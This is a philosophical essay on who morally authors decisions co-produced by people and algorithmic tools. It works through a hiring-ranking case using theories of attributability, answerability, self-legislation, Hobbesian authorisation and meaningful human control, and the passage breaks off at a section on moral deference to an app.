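# Moral Authorship in Decisions Shared by People and Machines

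## What does it mean to be the author of a moral choice?

A person is the author of a moral choice when they have settled, by their own judgement, the values the choice depends on, and are ready to give and defend their reasons. Philosophers have long asked what makes an act a person's own when many other people and circumstances help to bring it about. The question now arises daily for employers, banks, welfare offices and courts, which use software that scores, ranks or drafts. Many of their decisions are co-produced, meaning that their content depends on both human judgement and the output of an algorithm.

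The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives sentencing as an example. Judges in several American states consulted risk scores for parole and sentencing, and a 2016 investigation showed that they did not fully understand how the software calculated them, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. A judge who uses such a score certainly decides the sentence, but it is less clear that the judge, or anyone else, decided how much a predicted crime should weigh against the crime committed.

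### Who settles what in a hiring decision

Hiring shows the difficulty in a more ordinary setting. In *The Decision No One Authored*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Walton (2026) describes a firm that adopts a system trained on its own past hiring records. The system predicts which applicants will be "high performers" and returns a ranked shortlist from each pool. A recruiter reviews the ranking, which she may override at any point, and decides whom to advance. The firm can later identify who approved each applicant.

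By the time the list reaches the recruiter, other people have already made many of the decisions. The vendor chose the target variable, the quantity that the system predicts in place of what the firm actually cares about. Somebody had to choose whether "high performer" means productivity, length of stay, or some richer idea of what the firm should want in its people. The firm decided that this kind of prediction was a good way to choose staff, and its records brought in the likes and dislikes of every manager who ever wrote an appraisal. A fuller version of the case also needs a hiring manager, who sets the threshold, the point on the list below which nobody reads the application. If 400 people apply and the manager has the recruiter read the top fifty, the recruiter decides only which of those fifty go forward.

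Now suppose that the firm's past managers gave their best ratings to people with unbroken careers. An applicant who spent four years caring for a parent ranks 212th. Nobody at the firm decided that caring for a parent should count against an applicant. The vendor picked a target, the firm bought a product, the manager saved reading time, and the recruiter never saw the applicant's file.

The Stanford Encyclopedia says that software's design reflects the intentions of its developers, their managers and their clients, but does not determine how people will use it. Its example is a content-moderation tool, but the point also applies to hiring software. A recruiter can treat a ranking as an order in which to read applications, or as a finding about who deserves the job. The recruiter Walton describes does the latter, mistaking a proposal for evidence.

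A ranking is only one way for a machine to share a decision. The common forms leave quite different things to the person.

| Form | What the software supplies | What remains for the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A number, such as a 31 per cent chance of becoming a "high performer" | How much the number should count beside everything else in the file |
| Recommendation | A ranked list, or a plain "advance" or "reject" | Whether to follow it |
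| Draft | A written assessment or a rejection letter | Whether she would stand behind the reasons and the wording |
| Delegated action | The act itself: the software rejects everyone below the threshold and sends the letters | Nothing in the single case, only whatever say she had in the terms beforehand |

In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) discusses a very similar recruiter called Susan. Zeiser finds that it is most obviously hard to say whose value-judgements a decision reflects when a system makes recommendations, but that a less obvious form of the same problem arises when the system supplies only descriptive information, such as a bare score. This seems right, because somebody chose what the system would describe.

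### Three senses of "responsible"

The question of who was responsible for turning the carer down is ambiguous, because "responsible" can refer to at least three relations. Gary Watson separated two of them in 1996, in an exchange with Susan Wolf that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* recounts. An act is *attributable* to a person when it expresses that person's own values or character, or what Watson called a "fundamental evaluative orientation". A person is *accountable* for an act when others may rightly blame or sanction the person for it, or demand repair. Wolf had thought that attributing bad acts to bad selves was superficial. Watson defended the importance of attributability, but he agreed with her that blame raises a question of fairness that attribution does not, because it can be unfair to hold people to a standard that their circumstances made overwhelmingly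 hard to respect.

Shoemaker (2011) added a further sense, answerability, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*. A person is *answerable* for an act when others may rightly ask them for their reasons. On his view, answerability concerns a person's evaluative judgements, attributability concerns their character, and accountability concerns how much regard they show for others.

When no machine is involved, the three senses of responsibility usually apply to the same person. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) imagines Herbert, a human-resources executive who interviews the candidates, ranks them and signs off on the choice himself. A rejected candidate, April, complains that he turned her down because of her ethnicity, and a panel finds Herbert responsible. The panel might mean any of the three senses, but if the complaint is true, all three probably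 hold, because the prejudice was his, the reasons were his, and it is fair to blame him.

The recruiter with the ranking is in a different position, because her rejection of the carer need not express anything she values. She may well think that four years of nursing a parent shows the steadiness the job needs. The firm can still discipline her for the rejection because her name is on the file. It then holds her accountable for something that is not attributable to her, and whether that is fair is a separate question. The reverse can also happen. A colleague might dislike career gaps and be glad that the ranking puts candidates who have them near the bottom, but also have only ninety seconds for each file and a manager who punishes overrides. Her rejections do express her values, but Watson's point about fairness would still count against putting all the blame on her.

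Answerability is the hardest to place. Shoemaker argues that asking for a justification makes sense only where the person "is capable of offering a reason-based account" (quoted in Hubbs, 2013, *Answerability without Answers*). Shoemaker's example is a mother who goes on caring for her son, a serial killer, while judging him worthless. Her care reflects on her, but there is no point in demanding that she justify it. The recruiter cannot see into the model, so she cannot give the reasons why the carer was ranked 212th. Does that mean she is no longer answerable?

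Hubbs thinks that a person can be answerable without having an answer. He follows the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that "Why?" may be a proper question even when the answer is that there is no reason. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's paper of the same main title, goes further, arguing that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. For her, it depends on whether the act reflects the person's judgement about reasons, even one the person disowns. She gives the example of someone with sincere egalitarian views who still finds herself treating an applicant's race as a reason not to hire the applicant. Others may demand that this person justify doing so, whatever she says she believes.

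In the recruiter's case, Hubbs and Smith have the better argument. If having no answer removed the duty to answer, a firm could free its staff from that duty by buying a more opaque product. Shoemaker can accept this, because he had deep emotional attachments in mind, whereas the recruiter can give reasons for following the list.

But Anscombe also limits which questions a person has to answer. In an example that Hubbs retells, a man pumps water into a house without knowing that somebody has poisoned the water. He can say why he is working the pump, but he can reject the question "Why are you poisoning these people?" because he did not know that he was doing so. Similarly, the recruiter owes an answer when asked why she followed the ranking, but if she is asked why she passes over people who have cared for their parents, she may truthfully reply that she had no idea she did.

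So many people can answer for having used the system, but perhaps no one can answer for the standard it used to sort the applicants. Theories of authorship differ on what it would take for someone to answer for that standard.

### Self-expression

Harry Frankfurt (1971) and Gary Watson (1975) argued that an act is fully a person's own only if the person endorses the desire that moves them. Frankfurt thought this required a higher-order desire, a desire to be moved by that desire, while Watson thought the desire had to fit the person's values, meaning what they judge worth pursuing. By this test, acts done under hypnosis or compulsion are not fully the person's own.

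For Zeiser, asking who authored a decision means asking whose values it reflects. If Susan reviewed the job applications on her own, she would aim for diversity and a gender balance, sometimes put team spirit or a specialist skill first, and look for a good work ethic while staying wary of workaholics. If she instead used a ranking trained on ratings that mostly rewarded people who stayed at the office until nine, workaholics would rank highest, and choosing from the top of the list would no longer clearly express her values.

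If the records happen to match her tastes, then on this account she may be the author after all. A defender of the account might rightly add that a match is not enough, because a list she approves without reading can match her values by luck, and that her values must also help determine the choice.

What the account does not require is a working override. In a famous example of Frankfurt's, Jones does something for his own reasons while Black stands by, ready to make him do it should he waver. Jones has no way out, and he still seems responsible. Translate this into the office. The firm has configured the system to restore its own top twenty whenever the recruiter departs from them; she reads all the files with care and picks the same twenty. When someone acts "for reasons of his own", Frankfurt later wrote, it is "quite irrelevant" whether he could have done something else. She is the author,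 with a dead button. Her colleague, whose button works and who never reads a file, is not. (Critics doubt that Jones truly lacks alternatives, and the argument over that has run for decades.)

Wolf's objection is stronger. She imagined JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up to be the same sort of tyrant and is happy to be one. His cruelty fully expresses who he is, but his upbringing left him unable to see what is wrong with it, and Wolf doubted that it was fair to hold him responsible. A recruiter who learned her trade from the vendor's rankings, and who now sincerely prefers the candidates they put first, has a similar problem. The self-expression account makes her the author of a standard that the software taught her, because it defines authorship by the fit between a person and an act and largely leaves out how that fit came about.

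### Self-legislation

Immanuel Kant's account starts from the rule rather than the self. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that a moral law binds rational beings because they can regard themselves as its author. He called a will autonomous if it gives itself the law, and heteronomous if it takes the law from an inclination or an outside authority. Kant did not mean that people make morality up. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he noted that a lawgiver is the author of the obligation under a law, though not always of the law itself.

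Christine Korsgaard gave the idea a modern form in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argues that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act. It becomes one when they can endorse it in light of a practical identity, a description under which they value themselves, such as parent, friend or member of a profession.

To apply this, somebody first has to state the principle behind the ranking. It might be to pass over people whose working lives differ from those of the people this firm has rewarded so far. The recruiter then has to ask whether she could will that as a rule for hiring in general, even if she needed four years to nurse her own parent. If she can honestly say yes, she is the author of the rule, although she wrote none of it. If she says no and follows the list anyway, the rule is not hers. In the case as Walton describes it, nobody has stated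 the principle, so on this account the decision has no author.

"Employee of this firm" is also a practical identity, and a person can endorse doing what her employer reasonably asks. The recruiter might therefore be the author of her compliance. Complying is a moral choice, but a different one from deciding that people with unbroken careers make better colleagues.

### Authorisation

Thomas Hobbes based authorship on who owns an act rather than on anyone's state of mind. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, the sixteenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he asked whose act it is when one person acts in the name of another. Skinner (2007), in *Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives*, describes the chapter as Hobbes's most extended treatment of authorisation and representation. Hobbes took his terms from the stage. The *actor* speaks and acts, and the *author* owns those words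 and actions. He compared owning actions to owning goods, and defined authority as the right to do an act.

From this he derived rules that resemble the law of agency. An actor who makes an agreement on the author's authority binds the author as if the author had made it in person, but only within the limits of the commission. If the actor does wrong at the author's command, and was already obliged to obey, "not he but the author breaketh the law of Nature". If the actor only pretends to have authority, the agreement binds the actor alone, "there being no author but himself".

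On this account, the author of the hiring decision is the firm, or whoever within it had the right to give the commission. (Whether a firm can itself be an author is a separate question. Hobbes thought that a crowd becomes one person only through its representative, and that each member is an author of what the representative does.) The recruiter is an actor. The vendor is not the author either, unless it took the decision on itself. The software cannot be the author, because Hobbes held that "things inanimate cannot be authors", though he allowed that an overseer may represent a bridge or a hospital.

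Hobbes's account has much to recommend it. It gives the carer somebody to complain to, and the firm cannot escape responsibility by blaming the recruiter or the product. But it no longer requires an author to have thought about the matter. If a purchasing officer signs a contract without asking what "high performer" means, the firm still counts as author of every rejection that follows. The rule about wrongs done on command is worse. It implies that a recruiter who could see that the list was unfair, and passed it on because her contract required it, did no wrong of her own, which few people today would accept.

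Delegated action raises another problem for the scheme. Suppose that software with permission to send rejection letters also promises an applicant a place in next year's intake, which nobody authorised. Under the rule for pretended authority, the promise binds only the actor. But Hobbes was thinking of human actors. Here the actor is software, so the applicant has an agreement that no one is bound to keep.

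### Animator, author and principal

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) argued that the word "speaker" lumps together several roles. The *animator* is the body that produces the words, "the talking machine"; the *author* is "someone who has selected the sentiments that are being expressed" and the wording; and the *principal* is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to what they say. In casual conversation, one person fills all three roles. When an interpreter renders a politician's speech, the interpreter is the animator, the speechwriter is the author, and the politician is the principal.

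Goffman was describing speech, but Sidnell, in *Reframing Footing*, discusses a proposal by the anthropologist Paul Kockelman to extend these roles to every form of human action. The extension suits hiring well. A language model composed the letter to the carer, which begins "We regret", and the recruiter pressed "send". The recruiter is the animator and the firm is the principal. The best candidate for the author in Goffman's sense is the software or, if the author must be a person, the people who designed it. The decision behind the letter divides in the same way: the recruiter carries it out, the ranking supplied its content, and the firm is committed to it.

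So the word "author" has changed its meaning. Goffman's author is whoever does the composing, which is the part of the work that a machine can most easily take over. His principal is much closer to what Hobbes meant by an author. But the recruiter need not be a mere mouthpiece. In *Interactive Footing*, Goodwin (2007) analyses a story in which Ann quotes her husband, Don. Don is the author of the quoted words, and Ann holds him to account for them by telling the story, but she also takes her own stance towards what he did. Similarly, a recruiter who writes "the system did not select you" takes a different stance from one who writes "I did not select you".

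The carer who asks whose decision it was would therefore hear four different answers. On one view it was the recruiter's, if the recruiter's own values shaped it, and on another it was nobody's, as long as no one had adopted the principle. Hobbes would say it was the firm's, and Goffman would ask whether she meant who composed it, who sent it or who was committed to it. These answers address different questions. Hobbes wanted to know whom an act binds, which an organisation must settle in order to do business. The carer, however, is complaining that nobody thought about what her four years should count for.

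### A working definition and what it leaves open

Moral authorship, the idea that fits her complaint, means using one's own judgement to settle the values a decision depends on, and being ready to give and defend the reasons. The first half of this definition is close to Kant and Korsgaard, and the second half is answerability. Moral authors need not originate the values, since nearly everyone gets their idea of merit from somewhere else. They can also use a machine to retrieve files, do sums and propose a first draft. Legal ownership of the outcome is not enough for moral authorship.

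In copyright law, "author" also means the maker of a work, and the question is who holds the rights in it. Moral authorship does not depend on who wrote the text. A person can be the moral author of a rejection even if a machine wrote the whole letter, and someone who typed the letter by hand may not be the moral author of the rejection.

The word "settling" in the definition is disputed. As Walton reads him, Zeiser would accept a decision-maker who was in a position to endorse the value-judgements that the system presupposes. Walton thinks this is too weak. Somebody must at some point have faced the choice of values, recognised it as a choice and made it. Being willing to defend standards that one merely received shows, if anything, that one did not set them. The choice need not be original or repeated every day. A physician who signs a note drafted by software did not write her profession's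 standards, but she adopted them when she entered the practice. The firm in the hiring case did nothing comparable. It bought a tool with a built-in definition of merit, and the tool came with the evaluative frame, meaning the goals, standards and trade-offs taken as given in a decision.

Walton argues from cases, but other cases point the other way. A recruiter who has worked for twenty years without software may have developed her sense of a good applicant so gradually that she never chose it at any particular moment. It would still be odd to deny that her decisions are her own. Smith's view can easily account for this, because it doesn't require a person to have reflected on her reasons, or even to remember them, as long as she had them and others can reasonably expect her to defend them.

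Yet it is easy to endorse a finished list that is already on the screen, because people can find reasons for almost anything. If the recruiter would have defended the same list upside down with equal conviction, her defence is no evidence of what she values. Her readiness to endorse the list matters only if she might not have endorsed it, and finding that out requires looking at cases in which she actually judged. This favours Walton in practice, though it does not refute the more lenient view.

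The other open question is whether authorship comes in degrees. Zeiser and Walton both think that it does, or at least that its absence does. Walton adds that a serious failure at one point, such as never examining the system's purpose, can defeat authorship of the whole act. The two claims are compatible if authorship is like a chain, which can be stronger or weaker but never stronger than its weakest link. Self-expression comes in degrees more simply, since a shortlist can reflect Susan's concern for diversity but go against her distrust of workaholics. Hobbes instead drew boundaries, holding that people who limit their representative's commission own only what falls within the limit.

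The hiring case seems to need both ideas. The recruiter can be more or less fully the author of her choice among the fifty applicants whose files she reads, but she has no part in the standard that kept the carer's file from reaching her.

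## Can a person control an AI-shaped decision without being its author?

An obvious remedy for the carer's case is to give the recruiter more control. The firm could let her read all 400 files, explain each score to her, and stop punishing overrides. Philosophers and engineers have worked out in some detail how much control a person needs over a machine to be fairly held responsible for the results of using it. Most of them were thinking of weapons and cars, where people fear that nobody will be responsible.

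### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named that fear the "responsibility gap" in 2004. When an ordinary machine does harm, people trace the harm to a choice by its maker or operator. As Walton summarises Matthias, this may fail for systems that learn, because their behaviour can depend on data that nobody fully inspected and circumstances that nobody expected. The result is a harm, caused through a machine, for which no person seems fairly responsible. Sparrow (2007) applied the idea to weapons that choose their own targets. If such a weapon commits an atrocity, the programmer could not have predicted it, the commander did not choose that particular act, and it makes no sense to hold the weapon itself responsible.

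According to *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, the argument for a responsibility gap assumes that designers and users lack the control or knowledge that would make them responsible, and that the system cannot be responsible either. The paper also notes that writers on the gap mean different things by "responsibility". Sparrow mainly asked who could deserve punishment, whereas Kiener asks who has to explain and justify what happened.

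Several philosophers deny that there is a distinct problem here. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that technology does not create a responsibility gap, and so disagrees both with those who would halt the technology and with those who hope to bridge the gap. On Walton's reading, Tigard thinks the ways people hold one another responsible are flexible enough to include new kinds of agent. Königs (2022), also as Walton reports him, objects that nobody has properly specified when a gap would arise and that its supposed harms are overstated. *Responsibility gaps and technology* treats the dispute as a continuation of an older one about how much reactions such as resentment and gratitude should count in a theory of responsibility. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower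 ones, for failures of knowledge and for misplaced control.

The sceptics seem to be right about hiring. The ranking software rejects nobody by itself, and the carer could complain about the recruiter, the manager, the firm or the vendor. If anything, too many parties could be blamed. But someone can be to blame even if nobody considered how much four years of nursing a parent should count.

### Guidance control

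The best-developed answer to the responsibility gap is meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons, where it stood for the principle that people, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force. It became popular before anyone had a theory of what it meant, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

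They first reject the idea that a human presence is enough for control. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process but controls little that matters. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that a supervisor may be useless if the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities.

For a better idea of control, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who asked in 1998 what control people need over their own everyday acts. Their answer was *guidance control*, which requires that the process leading to an act, whether deliberation, habit or a craving, respond to reasons. If there were a strong reason to do something else, the process would lead the person to recognise that reason and act on it in a broad enough range of circumstances. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see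 a stranger in the street who needs help, know that she ought to go out, and stay indoors. The process that keeps her indoors does not respond to reasons well enough, so she is not fully responsible.

The process must also be the person's own. She must believe, on good evidence, that her choices affect the world and that others may judge her for those effects. A man who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this requirement, because he knows what he is relying on and cannot blame the coin. A brainwashed person does not meet it, even if she responds sensibly to reasons.

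Guidance control does not require that the person could have brought about a different outcome. The reference to other circumstances only describes how the actual process works. Frankfurt's Jones can therefore have guidance control when he acts for his own reasons, even though Black stands ready to force him.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act. They can therefore turn Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements into conditions on a whole system of people and machines, and they call these conditions tracking and tracing.

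*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not hold it if it were false. Suppose a viewer watches Federer serve for the match at Wimbledon, switches off and concludes that he has won. He has won, but rain had stopped play and she was watching a broadcast of last year's final. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she would have believed the same if he had lost.

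A machine can be right in the same accidental way. One image classifier seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies, but it was relying on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A hiring system might likewise identify the firm's best-rated staff by their unbroken careers. To find out what the system tracks, someone has to change one thing and hold the rest fixed. If a career gap doesn't predict how well a person will work, adding one to a file shouldn't change the score. The system should track people's reasons as well as facts, so if the firm came to think that caring for a parent should count in an applicant's favour, the results should change too.

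The condition does not specify in advance whose reasons matter. An automated car should follow the traffic rules set by a public authority, and perhaps some unwritten customs of the road, but not one driver's private interpretation of them. Which reasons are relevant is a moral question, and people who accept the condition may still disagree about whether a given system meets it.

*Tracing* requires that a system's behaviour trace back to at least one person, in its design or use, who is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly judge her for what it does. A drunk driver may likewise be incapable of control when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility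 but overestimate the weapon. Together they have both kinds of understanding, but no one person does, so there is a responsibility gap.

### Testing control on the hiring case

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns these conditions into four properties for designers to aim at. One of its two test cases is a hiring system in which applicants record video answers and software infers traits such as creativity and conscientiousness from their faces, words and tone of voice. The employer trained the software on current employees' interviews and annual appraisals, and sets the pass mark. Neither the employer nor the applicants learn how the software arrives at a score. The employer believes the system will save money and reduce discrimination.

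The properties apply equally well to the firm with the ranked shortlist.

| Property | What it requires | The firm in the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit moral domain | Someone states which moral reasons the system must respect, and where nobody should use it | The firm bought a tool for ranking applicants and never discussed career gaps |
| Compatible representations | Applicants, employer and software work with matching ideas of competence | The recruiter takes "high performer" to mean merit; the score measures likeness to people whom past managers rated well |
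| Ability and authority to match responsibility | People answer only for what they have authority over, and have authority only over what they are able to control | The recruiter may override any ranking, but she sees fifty files out of 400 and cannot tell what produced the order |
| Links to people aware of their responsibility | Those who make morally weighty decisions know it at the time, and others can find those decisions afterwards | The firm can name who approved each applicant, but not who decided what a career gap should cost |

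Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider each of the four properties necessary and a matter of degree, but they don't consider all four together sufficient. The firm does badly on every one. The researchers also say that a manager with the final say over hiring may be unable to use it if she merely signs off on the software's recommendations.

Walton thinks that on a natural reading the recruiter satisfies both tracking and tracing, because she can override the system, it follows the firm's stated reasons, and people who understand it stand behind it. That reading is too generous, at least when a manager's threshold keeps most of the files from her. Tracing is also doubtful. The vendor's engineers may know that the model marks down career gaps but expect their clients to answer for hiring, while the manager accepts that responsibility but thinks the score measures merit. The engineers and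 the manager are in the same position as the programmers and the commanders.

But Walton's argument needs only one case in which control is complete, and we can easily change the firm to provide one. Suppose the recruiter receives all 400 files and has two weeks to read them, with a note on each showing what raised or lowered the score. She can override the ranking without penalty. A director has studied the model and accepts that she is accountable to applicants for it. The recruiter now reads the carer's file and sees that the four-year gap lowered the score. She leaves the carer at 212th, because that is how the firm measures performance.

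### Owning a decision

Zeiser's *Owning Decisions* argues that a person can control a decision without fully owning it. In Zeiser's view, people own a decision when it reflects their own value judgements, which they should ideally be able to explain and justify. They lose some of that ownership when they use a tool that presupposes values they have not endorsed as their own, and those values significantly influence the outcome.

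This differs from the familiar worry that people will miss a machine's mistakes. If Susan, Zeiser's recruiter, finds that the software has misread an applicant's degree, she can correct the error. But if the software gives long hours more weight than she would, there is no error to correct, and she may never notice the difference. Zeiser's medical example is a program that uses doctors' past choices to predict which treatment doctors would choose for a patient with breast cancer. If a doctor reads its probabilities as recommendations, a forecast of what doctors tend to do replaces a judgment about which benefits are worth which side effects.

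Zeiser considers three remedies. Designers could show users the values in the system so that users can decide whether to endorse them. But methods for explaining software mostly show which features affected a result, and Susan needs to know whether it was reasonable for those features to affect it. Users could instead adjust the system to their own values, preferably by stating or selecting them, because software that guesses users' values from their past behaviour makes those values harder for them to see. Or the software could supply only facts, such as the probability that a mole is cancerous, and leave the choice of treatment to the doctor. This helps, but somebody still chose what to measure and how.

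Zeiser, drawing on work by Herman Veluwenkamp, also finds an ambiguity in the theory of meaningful human control. The theory requires a system to track reasons, but it is unclear whether these are the considerations that actually move a particular person or those that ought to count for anyone. A system could therefore follow sound moral norms, under a supervisor who accepts responsibility for it, and still not reflect the values of the person who uses it.

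### Who judged the frame?

Walton makes the broader claim that control can be complete even when nobody has judged the evaluative frame. His preprint is unreviewed. He founded Surmado, which builds AI systems for small businesses, and he says the analysis applies to his own commercial work too. He also discloses that several language models helped him with the literature search, drafting and revision. He says he set the standards and checked every claim himself, which is roughly what his theory requires of an author.

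He argues that tracking and tracing both describe a system's relation to a frame that is already in place. A system tracks the firm's reasons even if the firm took them from old records without examining them. Its behaviour can trace back to a director who understands exactly how it produces a ranking but has never asked whether "high performer" is the right thing to look for. Replacing the question of whom the firm should hire with the question of who will score well on a certain measure was a moral choice, but nobody at the firm treated it as one.

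Walton calls this an *answerability gap*, to distinguish it from the gap Matthias described. Many people are connected closely enough to the decision to answer for it, but none of them made the judgement they would have to answer for. Blame then tends to fall on the recruiter. The gap remains even if the vendor thought hard about "high performer" when designing the product, because nobody decided that it was a suitable standard for this job at this firm.

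To close the gap, Walton says, somebody must exercise judgement at five points. The *ends* are what the system is for, which in hiring means deciding what a "high performer" is. The *standards* are the criteria for a good result, and they have to come from outside the model, since otherwise its output would be judged by its own criteria. *Verification* means deciding what to check, what to check it against, and which consequences must wait for the check, then making sure the check happens. *Acceptance* is the moment when a proposal becomes an act, as when an employer sends rejection letters based on a ranking. Some programming tools have a setting, which developers call "YOLO mode", that removes this step by running whatever the software proposes. The *final form* is what goes out under someone's name, and that person has to take responsibility for it and for any effects they could have foreseen.

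Ends and standards make up the frame, and the other three points apply it to each result. Walton thinks all five are necessary. In the improved hiring case, the recruiter verifies the ranking and formally accepts it, but no one has judged the ends or the standards.

Walton uses the example of a support desk to show that the problem doesn't arise only because the firm's idea of merit is a bad one. Software at the desk orders incoming tickets by predicting which will escalate. Everyone agrees on what escalation means and that urgent tickets should come first. The operators understand the system and can change the order. Tracking and tracing both hold, even on a strict reading. But the operator has never decided how reliable a prediction must be before she acts on it, and she takes the tickets in the order they appear, so she is not the author of the ordering even though the frame is sound.

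The example is less clear-cut than Walton suggests. On his account, someone further up can be the author, so if the head of support chose the system after considering what customers need and how often it may be wrong, somebody has judged the frame. The example works only if no one did, which is plausible, since a firm might switch the feature on because it came with the software.

### Endorsing values and choosing them

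Walton says he differs from Zeiser mainly in requiring that a person actually judge a frame, not just be able to endorse it. Zeiser is stricter than this suggests. He does propose that users should be "able to" endorse a system's values, but he defines the loss of ownership in terms of values the user *has not* endorsed, and he says that a lucky match is not enough without insight into what the system values. Susan would have to look at the values and accept them. If she does so thoughtfully, and could have refused, it is hard to see how this differs from the adoption Walton allows in the physician's case.

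The remedy of adjusting the system, which Walton leaves out of his criticism, brings them closer still. If Susan has to set the weights for specialist skill, team spirit and diversity herself, she makes the choice of values that Walton asks for.

Zeiser and Walton still disagree about who has to judge. Zeiser asks whether a decision reflects the values of the person using the tool. Walton asks whether anyone judged the frame, even if it was a committee the user has never met. If a hiring committee had debated career gaps and written a rule, a recruiter who disliked the rule but applied it would not fully own her decisions in Zeiser's sense, but for Walton the ends and standards would have an author. Zeiser's question matters more to the recruiter, while Walton's is more useful to an organisation, where few people work only to standards they would have chosen.

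### Does control already cover the case?

A defender of meaningful human control can reply that the improved firm was never in control. Tracking requires a system to respond to the *relevant* moral reasons, but this one ranked the carer 212th because of a dislike of career gaps carried over from old appraisals. That is not a relevant moral reason, just as snow was not a relevant feature for the classifier. On this reply, the theory already shows what is wrong with the system, and authorship adds nothing.

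Walton accepts this reading of tracking but replies that it still presupposes a frame. He argues that anyone who calls the firm's idea of merit defective must have a better one in mind, and that someone must have been answerable for authoring that better idea. This does not follow, because reasons can be relevant without having an author. A bridge can be unsafe before anybody has written a safety code, and a ranking can be unfair to carers even if no one has yet worked out what a fair one would be.

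But the defender's reply also has a weakness. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. They imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. In their view tracking holds, because the weapon responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are wrong. By the same logic, a firm is in control of its hiring if it knows that its ranking marks down carers and wants it to. The defender can avoid this conclusion only by insisting that a system must track the reasons people ought to have, but then the commander's case fails the tracking condition too.

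So the defender has to choose between the two meanings of "reasons" that Zeiser distinguished. If a system has to track the reasons the firm actually has, the firm can be in full control while using a poor idea of merit that it never examined. If a system has to track good reasons, the carer's ranking fails the theory's test, but only because the ranking is wrong. A firm whose old records happened to contain a fair idea of merit would pass, even if nobody had ever considered that idea. Either way, control and authorship are different. Walton's rejoinder fails, but the ticket example supports his conclusion without it.

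That conclusion holds against tracking and tracing but is much weaker against the four properties. Walton quotes only the one requiring that responsibility match ability and authority. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want someone to state the moral reasons the system must respect, reconcile applicants' and employers' ideas of competence, and consider not using the system at all. Tracing requires only a person in a position to understand, whereas the four properties require people who make morally weighty decisions to know at the time that they are making them. A firm that did all this would have had to discuss what "high performer" should mean, and would probably have noticed the carers. Much of what Walton calls authorship is therefore already in the engineers' version of control, though they do not treat it as a separate requirement.

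### How much judgement can ordinary work bear?

If somebody must have faced the choice of values behind every decision, a great deal of office work failed the test long before software existed. Walton raises this objection himself and accepts that it did. He cites Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster, in which a part of the space shuttle repeatedly performed outside its tested limits and came back intact. Each safe return seemed to confirm that the limit did not matter, so going beyond it never looked like a decision. He thinks fluent software makes it easier for organisations to take on a frame that nobody chose, and that this leaves less trace. This empirical claim is plausible, but Walton argues for it without measuring it.

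He also limits what the test requires. People can settle ends and standards once, as the physician's profession did, and only verification, acceptance and the final form need fresh judgement in each decision. This seems reasonable for hiring. A recruiter who spends ten minutes on each file can read fifty applications in a little over eight hours, which is not much to ask when the applicants' livelihoods depend on it.

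Requiring judgement on every ticket is too much for the support desk. An operator who spent one minute checking whether each of her 200 daily tickets was in the right place would lose three hours and twenty minutes, and the software would have saved her no time. Walton says elsewhere that a person can be answerable while "nowhere near the moment of action", provided that she authored the ends and standards. This does not fit well with his claim that all five points are necessary and that three of them call for judgement every time. His looser condition is better. The head of support could decide that likely escalations come first, check a sample of predictions every week, and let operators take any ticket out of turn. She would then have made the judgement, and operators could work down the list.

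A standing rule is good enough here because the tickets are similar and a mistake only makes a customer wait longer. Zeiser similarly says that how much a gap in ownership matters depends on how much individual agency matters for the task. Individual agency matters more with job applicants, because a rule made in advance covers only the lives its makers had in mind. If nobody at the firm had thought about people who leave work to nurse a parent, the recruiter who opens such an applicant's file is the first person able to judge whether the rule fits.

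## Is a choice still one's own if a machine supplied the moral answer?

Suppose the recruiter suspects that it is unfair to mark the carer down for nursing a parent, but cannot make up her mind. She asks a service that she has good reason to trust on moral matters. The answer is that the four years should not count against the applicant, so she advances the carer. The decision may well be right, and only she had the power to make it, but she did not work out the moral part herself.

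*Moral deference* means adopting a moral judgement because another source supplies it, without grasping the reasons for it. Philosophers disagree about whether anything is wrong with it. Most of their work concerns deference to friends, priests and experts, but one of the best-known examples involves a machine.

### Google Morals

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions as reliably as Google Maps gives directions. Nobody thinks less of a person who uses Google Maps to find a restaurant, but many people feel there would be something wrong with using the moral app to find out whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the animal's suffering. Howell tries to explain this difference. He assumes that there are moral truths and that the app gets them right, so the explanation cannot simply be that its answers are mistaken.

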